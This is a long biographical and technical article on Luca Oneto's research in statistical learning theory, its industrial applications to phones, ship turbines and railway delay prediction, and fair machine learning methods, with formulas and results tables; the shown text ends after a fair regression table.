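# Luca Oneto: career and research in learning theory, fairness and trustworthy AI

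## Training in Genoa and the theory of learning from data, 2008 to 2016

Luca Oneto, born in 1986, is an Italian computer engineer. He studied at the University of Genoa, where he is now full professor of computer engineering. He works on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what a machine can infer from a limited number of examples, and on trustworthy AI, his umbrella term for AI that is fair, robust, private and explainable as well as accurate.

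Oneto received two degrees in electronic engineering, in 2008 and 2010, according to *Luca Oneto*, the biography on his laboratory's website, sAIfer Lab. He then worked as a consultant for departments of the university and for companies in European projects, including the railway firm Ansaldo STS. He received his doctorate in computer engineering in 2014 with a thesis called "Learning Based On Empirical Data", stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher until 2016, and then became an assistant professor.

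Oneto had been publishing for four years by the time of his doctorate. The earliest entry on the *Luca Oneto* page of dblp, an index of computer science papers, is a 2010 conference paper on the advantages and disadvantages of using learning theory to choose between models. Davide Anguita, Alessandro Ghio and Sandro Ridella co-wrote it, along with most of his early theoretical work. Anguita had received his doctorate from Genoa in 1993 and spent a postdoctoral year in Berkeley, according to the University of Genoa's *Davide Anguita curriculum vitae*, and was an associate professor when Oneto arrived. Ridella, a generation older, taught circuits and signal processing. The group worked at SmartLab, which the university set up in 2001. According to sAIfer Lab's *SmartLab*, the laboratory began with sensors and automation for assistive technology and later moved into machine learning.

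### Choosing a model from few examples

Suppose a program must learn to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has a few hundred correctly labeled images and a large class of possible rules to choose from. The risk of a rule is its expected error on new images, which nobody can compute because the distribution of the images is unknown. The empirical risk, the rule's average error on the training images, is easy to compute. But it tends to underestimate the risk of the rule that training selects, because training selects rules for their low empirical risk.

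The more rules there are to choose from, the more the empirical risk of the chosen rule can understate its true risk. Oneto (2020), in *Complexity-Based Methods*, a chapter of his textbook, explains that if the set of rules is small and one of them fits the data well, chance is an unlikely explanation, whereas in a large set some rule will probably fit well by luck. A generalization bound formalizes this intuition by limiting, with a stated probability, how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk.

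Most of the group's early papers concern the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, often after transforming the data with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples. Training does not determine all of the classifier's settings. Choosing the remaining ones is called model selection, and estimating how often the chosen model will be wrong is called error estimation. The group wanted to do both with few examples.

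Their main instrument was Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. To compute it, one throws away the true labels, assigns +1 or −1 to each example by the toss of a coin, finds the rule in the class that agrees best with the coin tosses, and averages the agreement over many rounds of tossing. In the group's scaling a value of 1 means that the class can reproduce any labeling whatever. The standard bound is then:

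L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + R̂(F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here L(f) is the risk of rule f, L̂(f) its empirical risk, R̂(F) the Rademacher complexity of the class F that contains it, and n the number of labeled examples. The last term, the confidence term, allows for an unlucky sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every rule in the class at once, so it applies to the rule that training picks. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as new data, that the loss on any example lies between 0 and 1, and that the researcher fixes the class before looking at the data.

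For model selection one computes the right-hand side for a series of ever larger classes and takes the smallest total. Larger classes lower the empirical risk and raise the complexity, so the minimum usually lies somewhere in between. This procedure is called structural risk minimization. (Oneto's later method for fairness, fair empirical risk minimization, starts from the same empirical risk and adds a limit on the difference in error between groups.)

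### What unlabeled examples can add

Data such as images is often easier to find than people to label it. *The Impact of Unlabeled Patterns in Rademacher Complexity Theory for Kernel Classifiers*, which Anguita, Ghio and colleagues presented at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2011, showed that unlabeled examples can tighten the bound on a classifier's error. The paper's title page lists its four authors alphabetically, while dblp lists Oneto first.

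The 3 in the confidence term is the sum of two corrections, which add one and two multiples of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The first is needed because the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over the whole class can exceed its average in an unlucky sample. That average gap is no larger than the average Rademacher complexity, but the researcher can only estimate this complexity from a single sample, and the estimate may be too low. The second correction allows for that error. Both corrections follow from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity can stray from its mean when no single example has much influence on it. Each uses half of the permitted failure probability δ, which is why the logarithm contains 2/δ.

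The second source of chance error affects only the complexity, which is computed with random labels. For the losses that the paper uses, a rule's loss on one label is exactly one minus its loss on the opposite label, so the true labels cancel out of the calculation and unlabeled images can be used too. The paper splits the data into m blocks of n examples each, where m is one more than the number of whole blocks that the unlabeled examples can fill, and averages the complexity over the blocks. Averaging reduces the fluctuations by a factor of √m, so the multiplier in front of the square root falls from 3 to 1 + 2/√m.

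With 1,000 labeled examples and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69 and the square root in the confidence term is about 0.043.

| Unlabeled examples | Blocks (m) | Multiplier | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.129 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 2.15 | 0.093 |
| 9,000 | 10 | 1.63 | 0.070 |
| 99,000 | 100 | 1.20 | 0.052 |
| without limit | ∞ | 1 | 0.043 |

The threefold reduction given in the abstract, from 0.129 to 0.043, is therefore a limit that is approached slowly, and only when there are far more unlabeled examples than labeled ones.

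The experiments used two unlabeled examples for every labeled one, so m was 3. Each of the 30 repetitions used small training sets drawn at random from the 13,074 images of zeros and ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 400 labeled and 800 unlabeled images, the guaranteed ceiling on the error fell from 34.90% to 29.16%. This drop of 5.74 points matches the formula for δ = 0.05. The classifier's actual error on test images was 1.79%, about a sixteenth of the new ceiling. With only 10 labeled images, the ceiling was 157.70%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

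The better bound improved the classifiers only slightly. The model chosen with the new bound had a slightly lower test error at ten of the thirteen training-set sizes, a slightly higher one at two, and the same error at one. The small gain is not surprising, because the new bound can change which class is chosen only through its steadier estimate of complexity. Its smaller confidence term is the same for every class under comparison, so it does not affect the choice.

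The paper's second method, which seems the more interesting of the two, reduces the complexity itself. A class of linear rules is normally a ball centered on the origin, because there is no reason to center it elsewhere. If the center were near the best rule, a much smaller ball, with lower complexity, would contain that rule. To find a center without using labels, Anguita and colleagues run a clustering algorithm that splits unlabeled examples into two groups. They label one group +1 and the other −1, train a classifier on these invented labels, and search around that classifier and its mirror image. They also replace McDiarmid's inequality with a sharper one, under which the confidence term shrinks along with the complexity.

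This time the gains were large. With 280 labeled images and 120 for finding the center, test error fell from 1.93% to 0.70% and the ceiling from 38.88% to 10.86%. But the method depends on the two classes forming separate clusters, which zeros and ones do unusually well. The authors concede this and add that the method would fail where the classes overlap heavily. Experiments on a single easy pair of digits do not show how often it would help elsewhere.

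### Testing without a test set

Most practitioners would hold back part of the data and test the model on it. These out-of-sample methods include cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests on each in turn; leave-one-out, in which each part is a single example; and the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and tests on the examples left out. An in-sample method trains on all the data and uses a bound to choose the settings and estimate the error. Although the bound is far above the true error, this approach can be useful when data is scarce, because holding back data does much more harm with fifty examples than with a million.

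Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2012), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Model Selection and Error Estimation for Support Vector Machines*, compared the two approaches on simulated and real datasets. They first had to rebuild the learning algorithm, because computing a bound requires the size of the class of rules. The usual support vector machine adds a penalty for complicated rules to the training error, and the size of the class cannot be determined from the weight of that penalty. An alternative form, called Ivanov regularization, sets the size directly. This leads to a less familiar optimization problem, but the group showed in separate work that standard solvers can handle it.

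The in-sample approach compared well overall, and its advantage lay in problems with few examples relative to the number of measurements on each. The paper's example is microarray data, which record the activity of thousands of genes, often in a small number of patients. On such problems the in-sample method could outperform cross-validation, leave-one-out and the bootstrap, though the authors acknowledge that out-of-sample methods give satisfactory results in many cases. This is consistent with the MNIST figures, because model selection only requires a bound to rank the candidates correctly, which it can do even when it is far too high as an estimate of error.

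### Two measures of complexity

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis entropy, or VC entropy, is an older measure of the same kind as Rademacher complexity. It comes from the theory of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis and counts, on a logarithmic scale, the different ways a class of rules can label a sample. It treats two labelings as different whether they disagree on one example or on all of them. Rademacher complexity takes the degree of agreement into account, and Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2013) call it the more powerful notion in *Some Results About the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Entropy and the Rademacher Complexity*.

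Each measure had its own results, so it was useful to relate the two. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2014), in *A deep connection between the vapnik-chervonenkis entropy and the rademacher complexity*, refined the known relations by a combinatorial analysis. Given the value of one measure, their results fix an interval in which the other must lie. No formula could convert one exactly into the other, because two classes can produce equally many labelings and still differ in how closely those labelings match random ones.

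Two years later Oneto, Anguita and Ridella (2016), in *A local Vapnik-Chervonenkis complexity*, extended the idea to local complexities. A global measure counts every rule in a class, including bad rules that no sensible training procedure would choose, while a local one counts only part of the class. The local VC entropy also reduces the computation that local Rademacher complexity requires in two-class problems.

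Oneto gathered this material, with much else, in a short ten-chapter textbook, *Model Selection and Error Estimation in a Nutshell* (Oneto, 2019; copyright dated 2020). The book starts from the work of the 1980s and leaves out most of the technical detail, because he wanted to show that a theory with a reputation for abstraction could be useful in practice. It opens with the problem of learning based on empirical data, which has nearly the same wording as the title of his thesis.

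### The trouble with very large networks

When the textbook came out, engineers were already training neural networks with far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and the standard bound could not guarantee that such networks would perform well on new data. *Deep networks are not too complex*, from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, notes that these models have so many parameters that they can fit random noise. A class of models that fits random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity of 1, so the bound on its error rate is at least 1, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 100%.

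A more serious problem for the theory arises when a model is large enough to reach zero training error, a point called the interpolation threshold. Beyond it, the empirical risk cannot fall any further but the complexity can still rise, so the bound implies that adding parameters will not help. In practice, after first falling as the theory predicts, the error on new data sometimes rises near the threshold and then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent.

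In *Do we really need a new theory to understand over-parameterization?* (2023), Oneto, Ridella and Anguita argue that, roughly, no new theory is needed. Their argument is easiest to follow in a conference paper from the year before, *Do We Really Need a New Theory to Understand the Double-Descent?* (2022). They first concede that bounds based on the complexity of a class of rules, which the group had studied for years, do not explain double descent. They then turn to bounds based on algorithmic stability, on which they had also published in 2015. Stability is measured without considering the class of rules. One replaces a single training example with a fresh one, trains again, and measures how much the loss on the removed example changes. A large change means the algorithm was memorizing. The size of this change need not grow with the number of parameters.

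Two experiments support the argument. The first fitted polynomials of increasing degree to eight points from a bent line. The Rademacher bound selected degree 2, the low point of the first descent, while the stability bound selected degree 16, well past the threshold, where the error had fallen again. The second experiment used 10,000 MNIST images and a one-layer model with random features, and showed the same pattern.

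This is a fair defense of existing theory. The failure of one family of bounds does not show that all of learning theory has failed, and in these experiments a known quantity does reflect the second descent. It is much weaker as an explanation. The paper's argument is that a model which improves beyond the threshold must be learning instead of memorizing, and must therefore be more stable. This infers stability from improvement, but an explanation would have to derive the improvement from stability and then say why the algorithm becomes stable at all. In the polynomial experiment, the algorithm becomes stable because the training objective includes a small penalty on curvature, so it prefers a smooth polynomial among the many that pass close to all eight points. Large networks often have no such explicit preference for smoothness, and people who ask for a new theory want to know why ordinary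 training should lead these networks to stable solutions.

It is also doubtful how far results from such small models apply to deep ones. Baldi (2024), in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, warns against this transfer, using mathematical examples to argue that the old rule against having more parameters than data points comes from shallow models and fails for deep ones. The 2023 article extends the evidence to deep learning algorithms, which partly answers the concern about scope. But an account of why training finds stable solutions is still needed, and on that point the case for doing without new theory remains unproved.

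## Engineering work on phones, ships and railways, 2012 to 2026

Oneto was an assistant professor in Genoa from 2016 to 2019, and much of his published work from those years used data from industry. In 2018 he set up ZenaByte, a university spin-off. The regional business site BizJournal Liguria calls him the founder, while other biographies call him a co-founder. The same site lists Amazon's cloud division, SAP, Hitachi Rail, Ansaldo Energia and the shipbuilder Damen among his industrial partners. He became an associate professor in Genoa on December 1, 2019.

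SmartLab began working with companies before Oneto did. It signed a research agreement with Ferrari in 2005 to analyze data from Formula One races, according to sAIfer Lab. In 2018, SmartLab opened RAIDLab, a joint laboratory with Hitachi Rail STS.

### Recognizing activities with a phone

A program can work out what a person is doing from movements recorded by sensors strapped to the chest or thigh, but the sensors are uncomfortable and people have to put them back in place after dressing. By 2012 an ordinary smartphone contained an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measure acceleration and rotation. In *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2013) tested whether a phone could do the same job as the strapped-on sensors.

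The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012) is a public dataset recorded from thirty volunteers aged 19 to 48. They wore a Samsung Galaxy S II at the waist while they stood, sat, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs. Each volunteer did the routine twice, once with the phone fixed to the left side of the belt and once with it wherever they preferred. The researchers filmed the sessions and labeled the data by hand from the video.

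The phone took 50 readings a second, which the group cut into overlapping windows of 2.56 seconds. They chose this length so that a window would hold about two steps, a full walking cycle, even for someone walking at half the normal pace. Each window also contains 128 readings, a power of two, which suits the standard algorithm for splitting a signal into frequencies. A filter separated the constant pull of gravity from the body's motion. The group then computed 561 features for each window, such as averages, correlations between directions and the energy in different frequency bands.

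This produced 10,299 windows. The windows from 70% of the volunteers formed the training set, and the other 2,947 formed the test set, so the test measured performance on people absent from the training data. The classifier used one support vector machine for each activity. The group had more than 7,000 training windows, enough to choose the classifier's settings by cross-validation instead of with its own bounds.

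The classifier labeled 96% of the test windows correctly. It confused sitting and standing in 71 of its 107 errors, and mistook 57 of the 491 sitting windows for standing. Anguita and colleagues attributed this to the phone's position at the waist, which moves little in either posture.

Earlier systems with dedicated sensors had reached 90.8% on twelve activities and 93.9% on five. Those systems were tested on different people and activities, so the comparison is better evidence that a phone is good enough than that it is superior. The new classifier also did 7% better than one the group had trained on an earlier dataset with acceleration data alone. The group credited the new features, although the recordings had changed too.

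The dataset has had more influence than the classifier. SmartLab counts over 2,500 citations of the paper. The group later released an updated version in the UCI Machine Learning Repository with the raw signals and the transitions between postures. Other researchers collected a further 5,744 examples from 30 participants for work on assisted living. However, the original recordings were all made in a laboratory, and none of the participants was older than 48. The 96% result therefore does not show how well the method would work for an elderly person at home.

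### Estimating wear in a warship's turbine

Condition-based maintenance uses sensor data to estimate the state of machinery. It aims to avoid both running an engine until it breaks and replacing parts on a fixed schedule while some still work. In *Machine learning approaches for improving condition-based maintenance of naval propulsion plants*, Coraddu, Oneto and colleagues (2016) applied it to the gas turbine of a frigate. Andrea Coraddu, then also in Genoa, has remained Oneto's main collaborator on ships.

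The data came from a simulator of the ship's hull, propeller, gearbox, turbine and controller. Its developers had adjusted it over the years against similar real plants. Two coefficients describe the wear. The compressor coefficient falls from 1 (no decay) to 0.95 and the turbine coefficient from 1 to 0.975, both in steps of 0.001, which gives 51 compressor states and 26 turbine states. Combined with nine speeds from 3 to 27 knots, these give the 11,934 cases in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants* (2014).

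For each case the simulator calculates 16 quantities, including shaft torque, fuel flow, and temperatures and pressures at several points in the turbine. A model must learn to work backwards from these quantities to estimate the two wear coefficients, which no instrument on board measures directly.

Coraddu and colleagues concluded that machine learning methods were effective at this, but the test was favorable. Neighboring cases differ by only a thousandth in one coefficient, so a model trained on part of such a grid and tested on the rest only has to interpolate between close values. A turbine at sea can also have faulty sensors, or faults that the simulator does not include.

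*Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants Data Set*, by Cipollini, Oneto and colleagues, describes a later and much larger dataset of 589,223 cases. They explain that confidentiality agreements with the Navy ruled out real data, so they used a simulator validated against it. They add that, more generally, sensor readings are cheap, but labeling them with the true state of decay is expensive and sometimes impossible. Of two papers in 2018, *Condition-based maintenance of naval propulsion systems with supervised data analysis* relied on labeled examples, while the other, by Cipollini and colleagues, tried to use as little feedback from the ship's operators as possible.

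These were tests of method, and none put a system on a working ship. Adiyono and Hidayat (2026) were still using the first dataset's 11,934 cases as a benchmark in March 2026.

### Predicting train delays

The group had real data for its railway work. Rete Ferroviaria Italiana (RFI), which manages Italy's rail network, controlled about 10,000 trains a day, each passing about twelve checkpoints such as stations and switches. Its existing system predicted delays using fixed rules written by railway experts. In *Delay Prediction System for Large-Scale Railway Networks based on Big Data Analytics* (2016), Oneto, Fumeo and colleagues tried to improve on those predictions by learning from past train movements.

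Whenever a train reaches a checkpoint, their system predicts its delay at every later one. It uses arrival and departure times across the network, and the time trains spend standing at checkpoints and running between them. Each pair of current and later checkpoints needs its own model. That means about 60 models per train and 600,000 for the whole country, which the system would have to retrain daily as new records arrived.

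Training therefore had to be cheap. The group used extreme learning machines, neural networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are set at random and never changed. Training only finds the output weights w, by solving

w* = argmin ‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here y holds the delays recorded in the past, and each row of A holds the hidden layer's output for one past situation. The first term is the squared error on the training data, and the second penalizes large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Because A is fixed, this is a least-squares problem with a single best solution, whereas training all the layers of a network can get stuck in a poor one. The group either stored A in memory or recomputed it, depending on the size of each problem, which cut the training time for the whole experiment from 15 hours to about one hour, on four small rented machines.

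RFI supplied almost a year of anonymized records from two areas of Italy, covering more than a thousand trains and two hundred checkpoints. The researchers replayed these records day by day and compared both systems' predictions with what had happened. The average error fell by about 40%, from 3.3 minutes to 2.0. The improvement was largest for the next checkpoint and smaller for later ones.

| Checkpoint predicted | Error of RFI's system (minutes) | Error of the new system (minutes) |
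|---|---|---|
| Next | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Second | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Third | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Fourth | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The gain also varied widely between trains. The error fell from 4.8 to 2.3 minutes for one train, but only from 3.0 to 2.9 for another. Oneto and colleagues attribute the improvement to using the state of the whole network instead of only local conditions. This is plausible, but the new system also learned from data and updated itself daily, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

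Bad weather delays trains, but train records reflect it only indirectly. In a second paper of 2016, *Advanced analytics for train delay prediction systems by including exogenous weather data*, the group added information from national weather services and found that it improved the predictions significantly. Oneto, Fumeo and colleagues (2017) then addressed the choice of settings in *Dynamic delay predictions for large-scale railway networks*. Trying many settings on the same held-back data will eventually turn up one that suits those data by luck, which is another form of the problem caused by too large a class of rules. To deal with this, they used thresholdout, a technique from the theory of data privacy. It reveals the result on held-back data only when that result clearly differs from the one on the training data, and then adds a little noise. A 2018 journal article, *Train Delay Prediction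 Systems*, again reported an improvement over existing systems.

All of this was tested on historical records. Fumeo presented the work at a rail industry conference in Naples, in *Train Delay Prediction System for Large-Scale Railway Networks*, and said it could be used in RFI's own information systems in the future.

### From data alone to informed machine learning

The delay predictor had replaced the experts' rules, but the next railway project brought back some of their knowledge. In *A dynamic, interpretable, and robust hybrid data analytics system for train movements*, Oneto, Buselli and colleagues (2020) explain that models that learn only from data are hard to interpret, cope badly with rare events, and need representative examples, which may not exist if the network changes quickly. Models based on experience are easier to understand and more robust, but less accurate because they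 miss many of the factors that affect a train. On Italian data, the group's hybrid of the two handled unusual events and changes in the network better than either.

The ship studies had a similar shortage, because labeled examples of wear were so hard to get. Informed machine learning, which combines data with prior knowledge such as the laws of physics, is a natural response. The theory from Oneto's early career suggests that it should help, because knowledge that rules out part of a class of models lowers the class's complexity and so tightens the generalization bound. If the knowledge is wrong, however, it may exclude the best model, and more data will not correct the error. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2025) examined the theory in *Informed Machine Learning: Excess risk and generalization*, where excess risk means how much worse the chosen model is than the best one available.

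A 2025 review by Zampini, Parodi and colleagues, including Oneto and Coraddu, sorts industrial models into full-, zero- and partial-knowledge models. The frigate simulator is a full-knowledge model, built from an understanding of the machinery, and the first delay predictor is close to a zero-knowledge one. Partial-knowledge models combine the two approaches. The categories are not sharply separated, because even the phone classifier's designers used what they knew about walking to choose the window length.

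Parodi, Ferro and colleagues (2025), again including Oneto, studied three ways of adding knowledge in *Physics Informed Machine Learning for Power Flow Analysis*. Power flow analysis works out the voltages and flows in an electricity grid from the power that enters and leaves it. Knowledge can go in before training (pre-processing), for example as an input calculated from a known formula. It can go into the training itself (in-processing), usually by minimizing

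L̂(f) + λP(f)

where L̂(f) is the empirical risk, P(f) measures how badly the model's answers violate a physical law, and λ sets the weight of that violation. Or it can correct the finished answer (post-processing), for instance by adjusting the predicted flows until they balance at every junction. A penalty only discourages violations, whereas a correction can remove them altogether, though a prediction that obeys the law can still be wrong.

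Oneto and Davide Chicco have also analyzed medical records of patients with conditions including sepsis, chronic kidney disease and neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, according to dblp.

### Railway law and the upkeep of models

Better predictions help a dispatcher decide which of two late trains should wait, and the trains may belong to competing companies. Ducuing, Oneto and Canepa (2019) asked whether existing railway laws were adequate to regulate the fairness and accountability of machine learning models. Charlotte Ducuing is a legal scholar at KU Leuven, and Renzo Canepa worked at RFI. Both institutions were partners of the University of Genoa in a European railway project, according to IN2DREAMS's *Data Analytics Scenarios* (2019).

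The delay study shows why the question is practical. The new system's average error ranged from 0.9 to 2.9 minutes across the trains listed in the study. If the larger errors fell mostly on one company's trains, that company could lose out without anyone intending it. Accountability is harder still, because people can read and challenge an expert's fixed rule, but a system that retrains 600,000 models a day may have replaced the model behind a disputed decision by the next morning.

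*Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026), a survey with Oneto as last author, brings together two sets of working practices for keeping track of such systems. DataOps covers collecting, processing and delivering data. MLOps covers putting models into service and maintaining them, which includes retraining them and recording versions.

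The survey assesses trust on five dimensions: robustness, interpretability, fairness, sustainability and privacy. It recommends that operators keep monitoring more than a model's accuracy after its release. The technical measures include sustainability and non-regressiveness, meaning that an update should not introduce new errors. The human-related measures include robustness, fairness and privacy. Interpretability is not among these examples, perhaps because it is harder to reduce to a number to check daily.

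Several of the difficulties that Cinà and colleagues describe also arose in the railway project. Transport systems produce large amounts of data in many formats, from tables to video, and a late answer may be useless, as when a route recommendation arrives after the traffic has changed. The patterns in the data also shift, so models need regular retraining. Newer difficulties include using language models to explain results to staff and complying with the EU's AI Act. The research is also fragmented. The most comprehensive of the earlier surveys that Cinà and colleagues compared left out MLOps and, in discussing trust, covered only robustness and privacy.

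## Fairness research with Pontil and Donini, 2016 to 2022

Oneto, who worked in learning theory, came to fairness research through two researchers at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa. He had worked with Michele Donini on kernel methods since 2016, and in 2018 they began publishing with Massimiliano Pontil, who also held a post at University College London. They wanted to keep sensitive attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, from unfairly influencing predictions.

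The dblp database lists ten papers from 2019 and 2020 that Oneto wrote with Pontil, Donini or both, including four at NeurIPS. Donini had meanwhile moved to Amazon Web Services. As of March 2026, the last paper listed with Pontil is from 2020 and the last with Donini is from 2022. When Oneto returned to their main method in 2023, his co-authors were Danilo Franco and Anguita.

Oneto received Amazon's AWS Machine Learning Research Award in March 2019. The same year, he won the Marco Somalvico prize, which the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence gives every two years to the best young Italian researcher in the field. According to BizJournal Liguria, he also became the youngest person to qualify for a full professorship in computer engineering and in computer science. He spent part of this period at the University of Pisa, which he lists as his affiliation in *Learning Fair and Transferable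 Representations* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2019), and returned to Genoa in December 2019.

### Limiting the difference in error

Suppose a bank trains a classifier to decide who should get a loan. Ordinary training minimizes the empirical risk, and it can reach a low average while making many of its mistakes on one small group. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, add a constraint to prevent this. Their method, fair empirical risk minimization (FERM), looks for the classifier f that solves

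minimize L̂(f) subject to |L̂₁⁺(f) − L̂₂⁺(f)| ≤ ε̂

Here L̂(f) is the empirical risk, and L̂₁⁺(f) and L̂₂⁺(f) are the average errors on the positive cases in groups 1 and 2. In the loan example, the positive cases are the applicants who repaid. ε̂ is the largest tolerated difference between the two average errors.

If every mistake counts as 1 and ε̂ is zero, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups. This is equal opportunity, a condition that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016. It does not limit errors on people who would fail to repay. Adding the same constraint for them gives a stricter condition, equalized odds.

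A classifier that is fair on past applicants may still be unfair to new ones. The paper's main theorem therefore extends a generalization bound to fairness. Let B(n) be the gap between risk and empirical risk that such a bound allows with n examples. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of positive cases in the two groups, and set ε̂ = ε + B(n₁) + B(n₂). Then, with high probability,

L(f̂) − L(f*) ≤ 2B(n)

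|L₁⁺(f̂) − L₂⁺(f̂)| ≤ ε + 2B(n₁) + 2B(n₂)

where f̂ is the trained classifier and f* is the best one whose true difference is at most ε. The extra slack in ε̂ keeps an unlucky sample from ruling out f*. With enough data, f̂ becomes about as accurate as f* and about as fair as required.

The fairness guarantee depends on the number of positive cases in each group, so it is weak when one group has few. If the margin B shrinks as 1/√n, it is about 2.2 times as wide for a group with 200 positive cases as for a group with 1,000.

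### From a constraint to a preprocessing step

Counting mistakes makes the optimization problem hard to solve, because a tiny change in the classifier can flip a decision. Donini and colleagues therefore replace the count with smoother losses. The objective uses the usual support vector machine loss, and the constraint uses a linear loss, (1 − y·f(x))/2, where y is +1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones. When ε̂ is zero, the constraint only requires that the positive cases in both groups have the same average score.

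For a linear classifier this has a simple geometric meaning. The score is w·x, a weighted sum of a person's features, so a group's average score is w·u, where u is the average feature vector of its positive cases. The two averages are equal when

w·(u₁ − u₂) = 0

that is, when the weights are orthogonal to the difference between the group means.

Suppose there are two features and the means differ by (0.4, 0.2). The condition is 0.4w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 0, so w₁ = −0.5w₂, and the score becomes

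w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₂(x₂ − 0.5x₁)

One can therefore replace the second feature with x₂ − 0.5x₁, drop the first, and train any linear model in the usual way. If the group means are (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4), the new feature averages 0.15 in both groups. In general, the method drops the feature with the largest difference in means and subtracts a multiple of it from each of the others. The preprint inverts the ratio that gives this multiple, but the published formula is correct. With a kernel, the same condition applies to the transformed data, and standard solvers can handle it.

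Equal averages do not ensure equal approval rates. If everyone in one group scores 0.1, all of them pass a threshold of zero. If half of the other group score 1 and half score −0.8, the average is also 0.1 but only half pass. The paper puts an upper limit on this discrepancy using a quantity computed from the data. That quantity was between 0.03 and 0.06 on the five real datasets.

In the NIPS referee reports on the paper (2018), one referee noted that earlier work had matched whole distributions of errors instead of averages. Another thought the linear loss limited the method's impact, and a third found the theory mostly standard but the method a useful baseline. On the first point, the published version notes that matching more than averages makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a poor solution. Matching only averages seems a reasonable trade-off, given how small the measured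 discrepancy was.

### What fairness cost in accuracy

The five datasets range from 452 hospital patients to about 45,000 people in a census. The tasks were to detect an irregular heartbeat (Arrhythmia), predict violent reoffending (COMPAS), predict an income above $50,000 (Adult), judge credit risk (German) and tell whether someone had ever used heroin (Drug). The table covers nonlinear classifiers that could use the sensitive attribute. Each cell shows accuracy, then the gap between the groups' true positive rates. Hardt's method adjusts the outputs of a classifier after training.

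| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Ordinary support vector machine | Hardt's method | FERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | Gender | 0.79 / 0.14 | 0.74 / 0.07 | 0.79 / 0.03 |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.76 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.08 | 0.73 / 0.05 |
| Adult | Gender | 0.84 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.01 |
| German | Foreign status | 0.74 / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.11 | 0.73 / 0.05 |
| Drug | Ethnicity | 0.82 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.07 |

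FERM cut the gap on every dataset and lost at most three points of accuracy. Another baseline kept the ordinary classifier but chose the settings with the smallest gap among those that reached at least 90% of the best accuracy. This hardly helped on the Drug data, where the gap was still 0.38. A method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues, which constrains linear classifiers during training, achieved smaller gaps than linear FERM on Arrhythmia and Drug, but its accuracy was eight and ten points lower, respectively.

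Two features of the tests favor FERM. They excluded datasets on which an ordinary classifier had a gap of 0.1 or less, so the results do not show how the constraint affects accuracy when there is little unfairness to remove. They also left out more flexible models, such as forests of decision trees with non-convex constraints, which one referee thought might do better on both accuracy and fairness.

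Oneto, Donini and Pontil soon extended the method to numerical predictions and continuous sensitive attributes, such as age, in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*. Other researchers have since built on this work, for example in *f-FERM* (2023), a robust variant, and *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* still cited it in 2026.

### Fair regression by percentiles

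In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020), Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, including Oneto and Pontil, studied predicting numbers, such as salaries or grades. They required demographic parity, meaning that predictions must have the same distribution in every group, not just the same average.

Their method starts from any trained model. It finds the percentile of a person's predicted score within that person's own group, looks up the score at the same percentile in every group, and averages these scores, weighted by group size:

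g(x, s) = Σ p_r · Q_r(F_s(f(x, s)))

Here f(x, s) is the original prediction for a person with features x in group s, and F_s converts it into its percentile within that group. Q_r gives the score at that percentile in group r, p_r is the share of the population in group r, and the sum runs over all groups.

For example, if two groups of equal size have 80th percentiles of 70 and 50, everyone at the 80th percentile of either group receives 60. If the first group made up three quarters of the population, those same people would receive 65.

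The average is the right compromise because the goal is to change the original predictions as little as possible, measured by squared error. Moving both scores to 60 gives a squared error of 10² = 100 per person. Raising the lower score to 70 would give 20² = 400 for half of the people and 0 for the rest, an average of 200. Chzhen and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfying demographic parity has a lower expected squared error. The resulting distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter of the title, the distribution to which all the groups' scores can be moved with the smallest average squared change.

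Unlabeled examples are useful here, as in Oneto's early work on error bounds, because computing percentiles requires people's features but not their true outcomes. The fairness guarantee holds for any data distribution and any starting model. It limits the largest difference between the groups in the share of people below any given score. If the smaller group has N unlabeled examples, the expected value of this difference is at most 6/√(N + 1), or about 0.06 when N is 10,000.

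The next table shows the results with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each cell gives the mean squared error, then the gap. The rival method is by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues.

| Prediction | Ordinary forest | Agarwal's method | Percentile method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | 0.020 / 0.45 | 0.029 / 0.13 | 0.033 / 0.08 |
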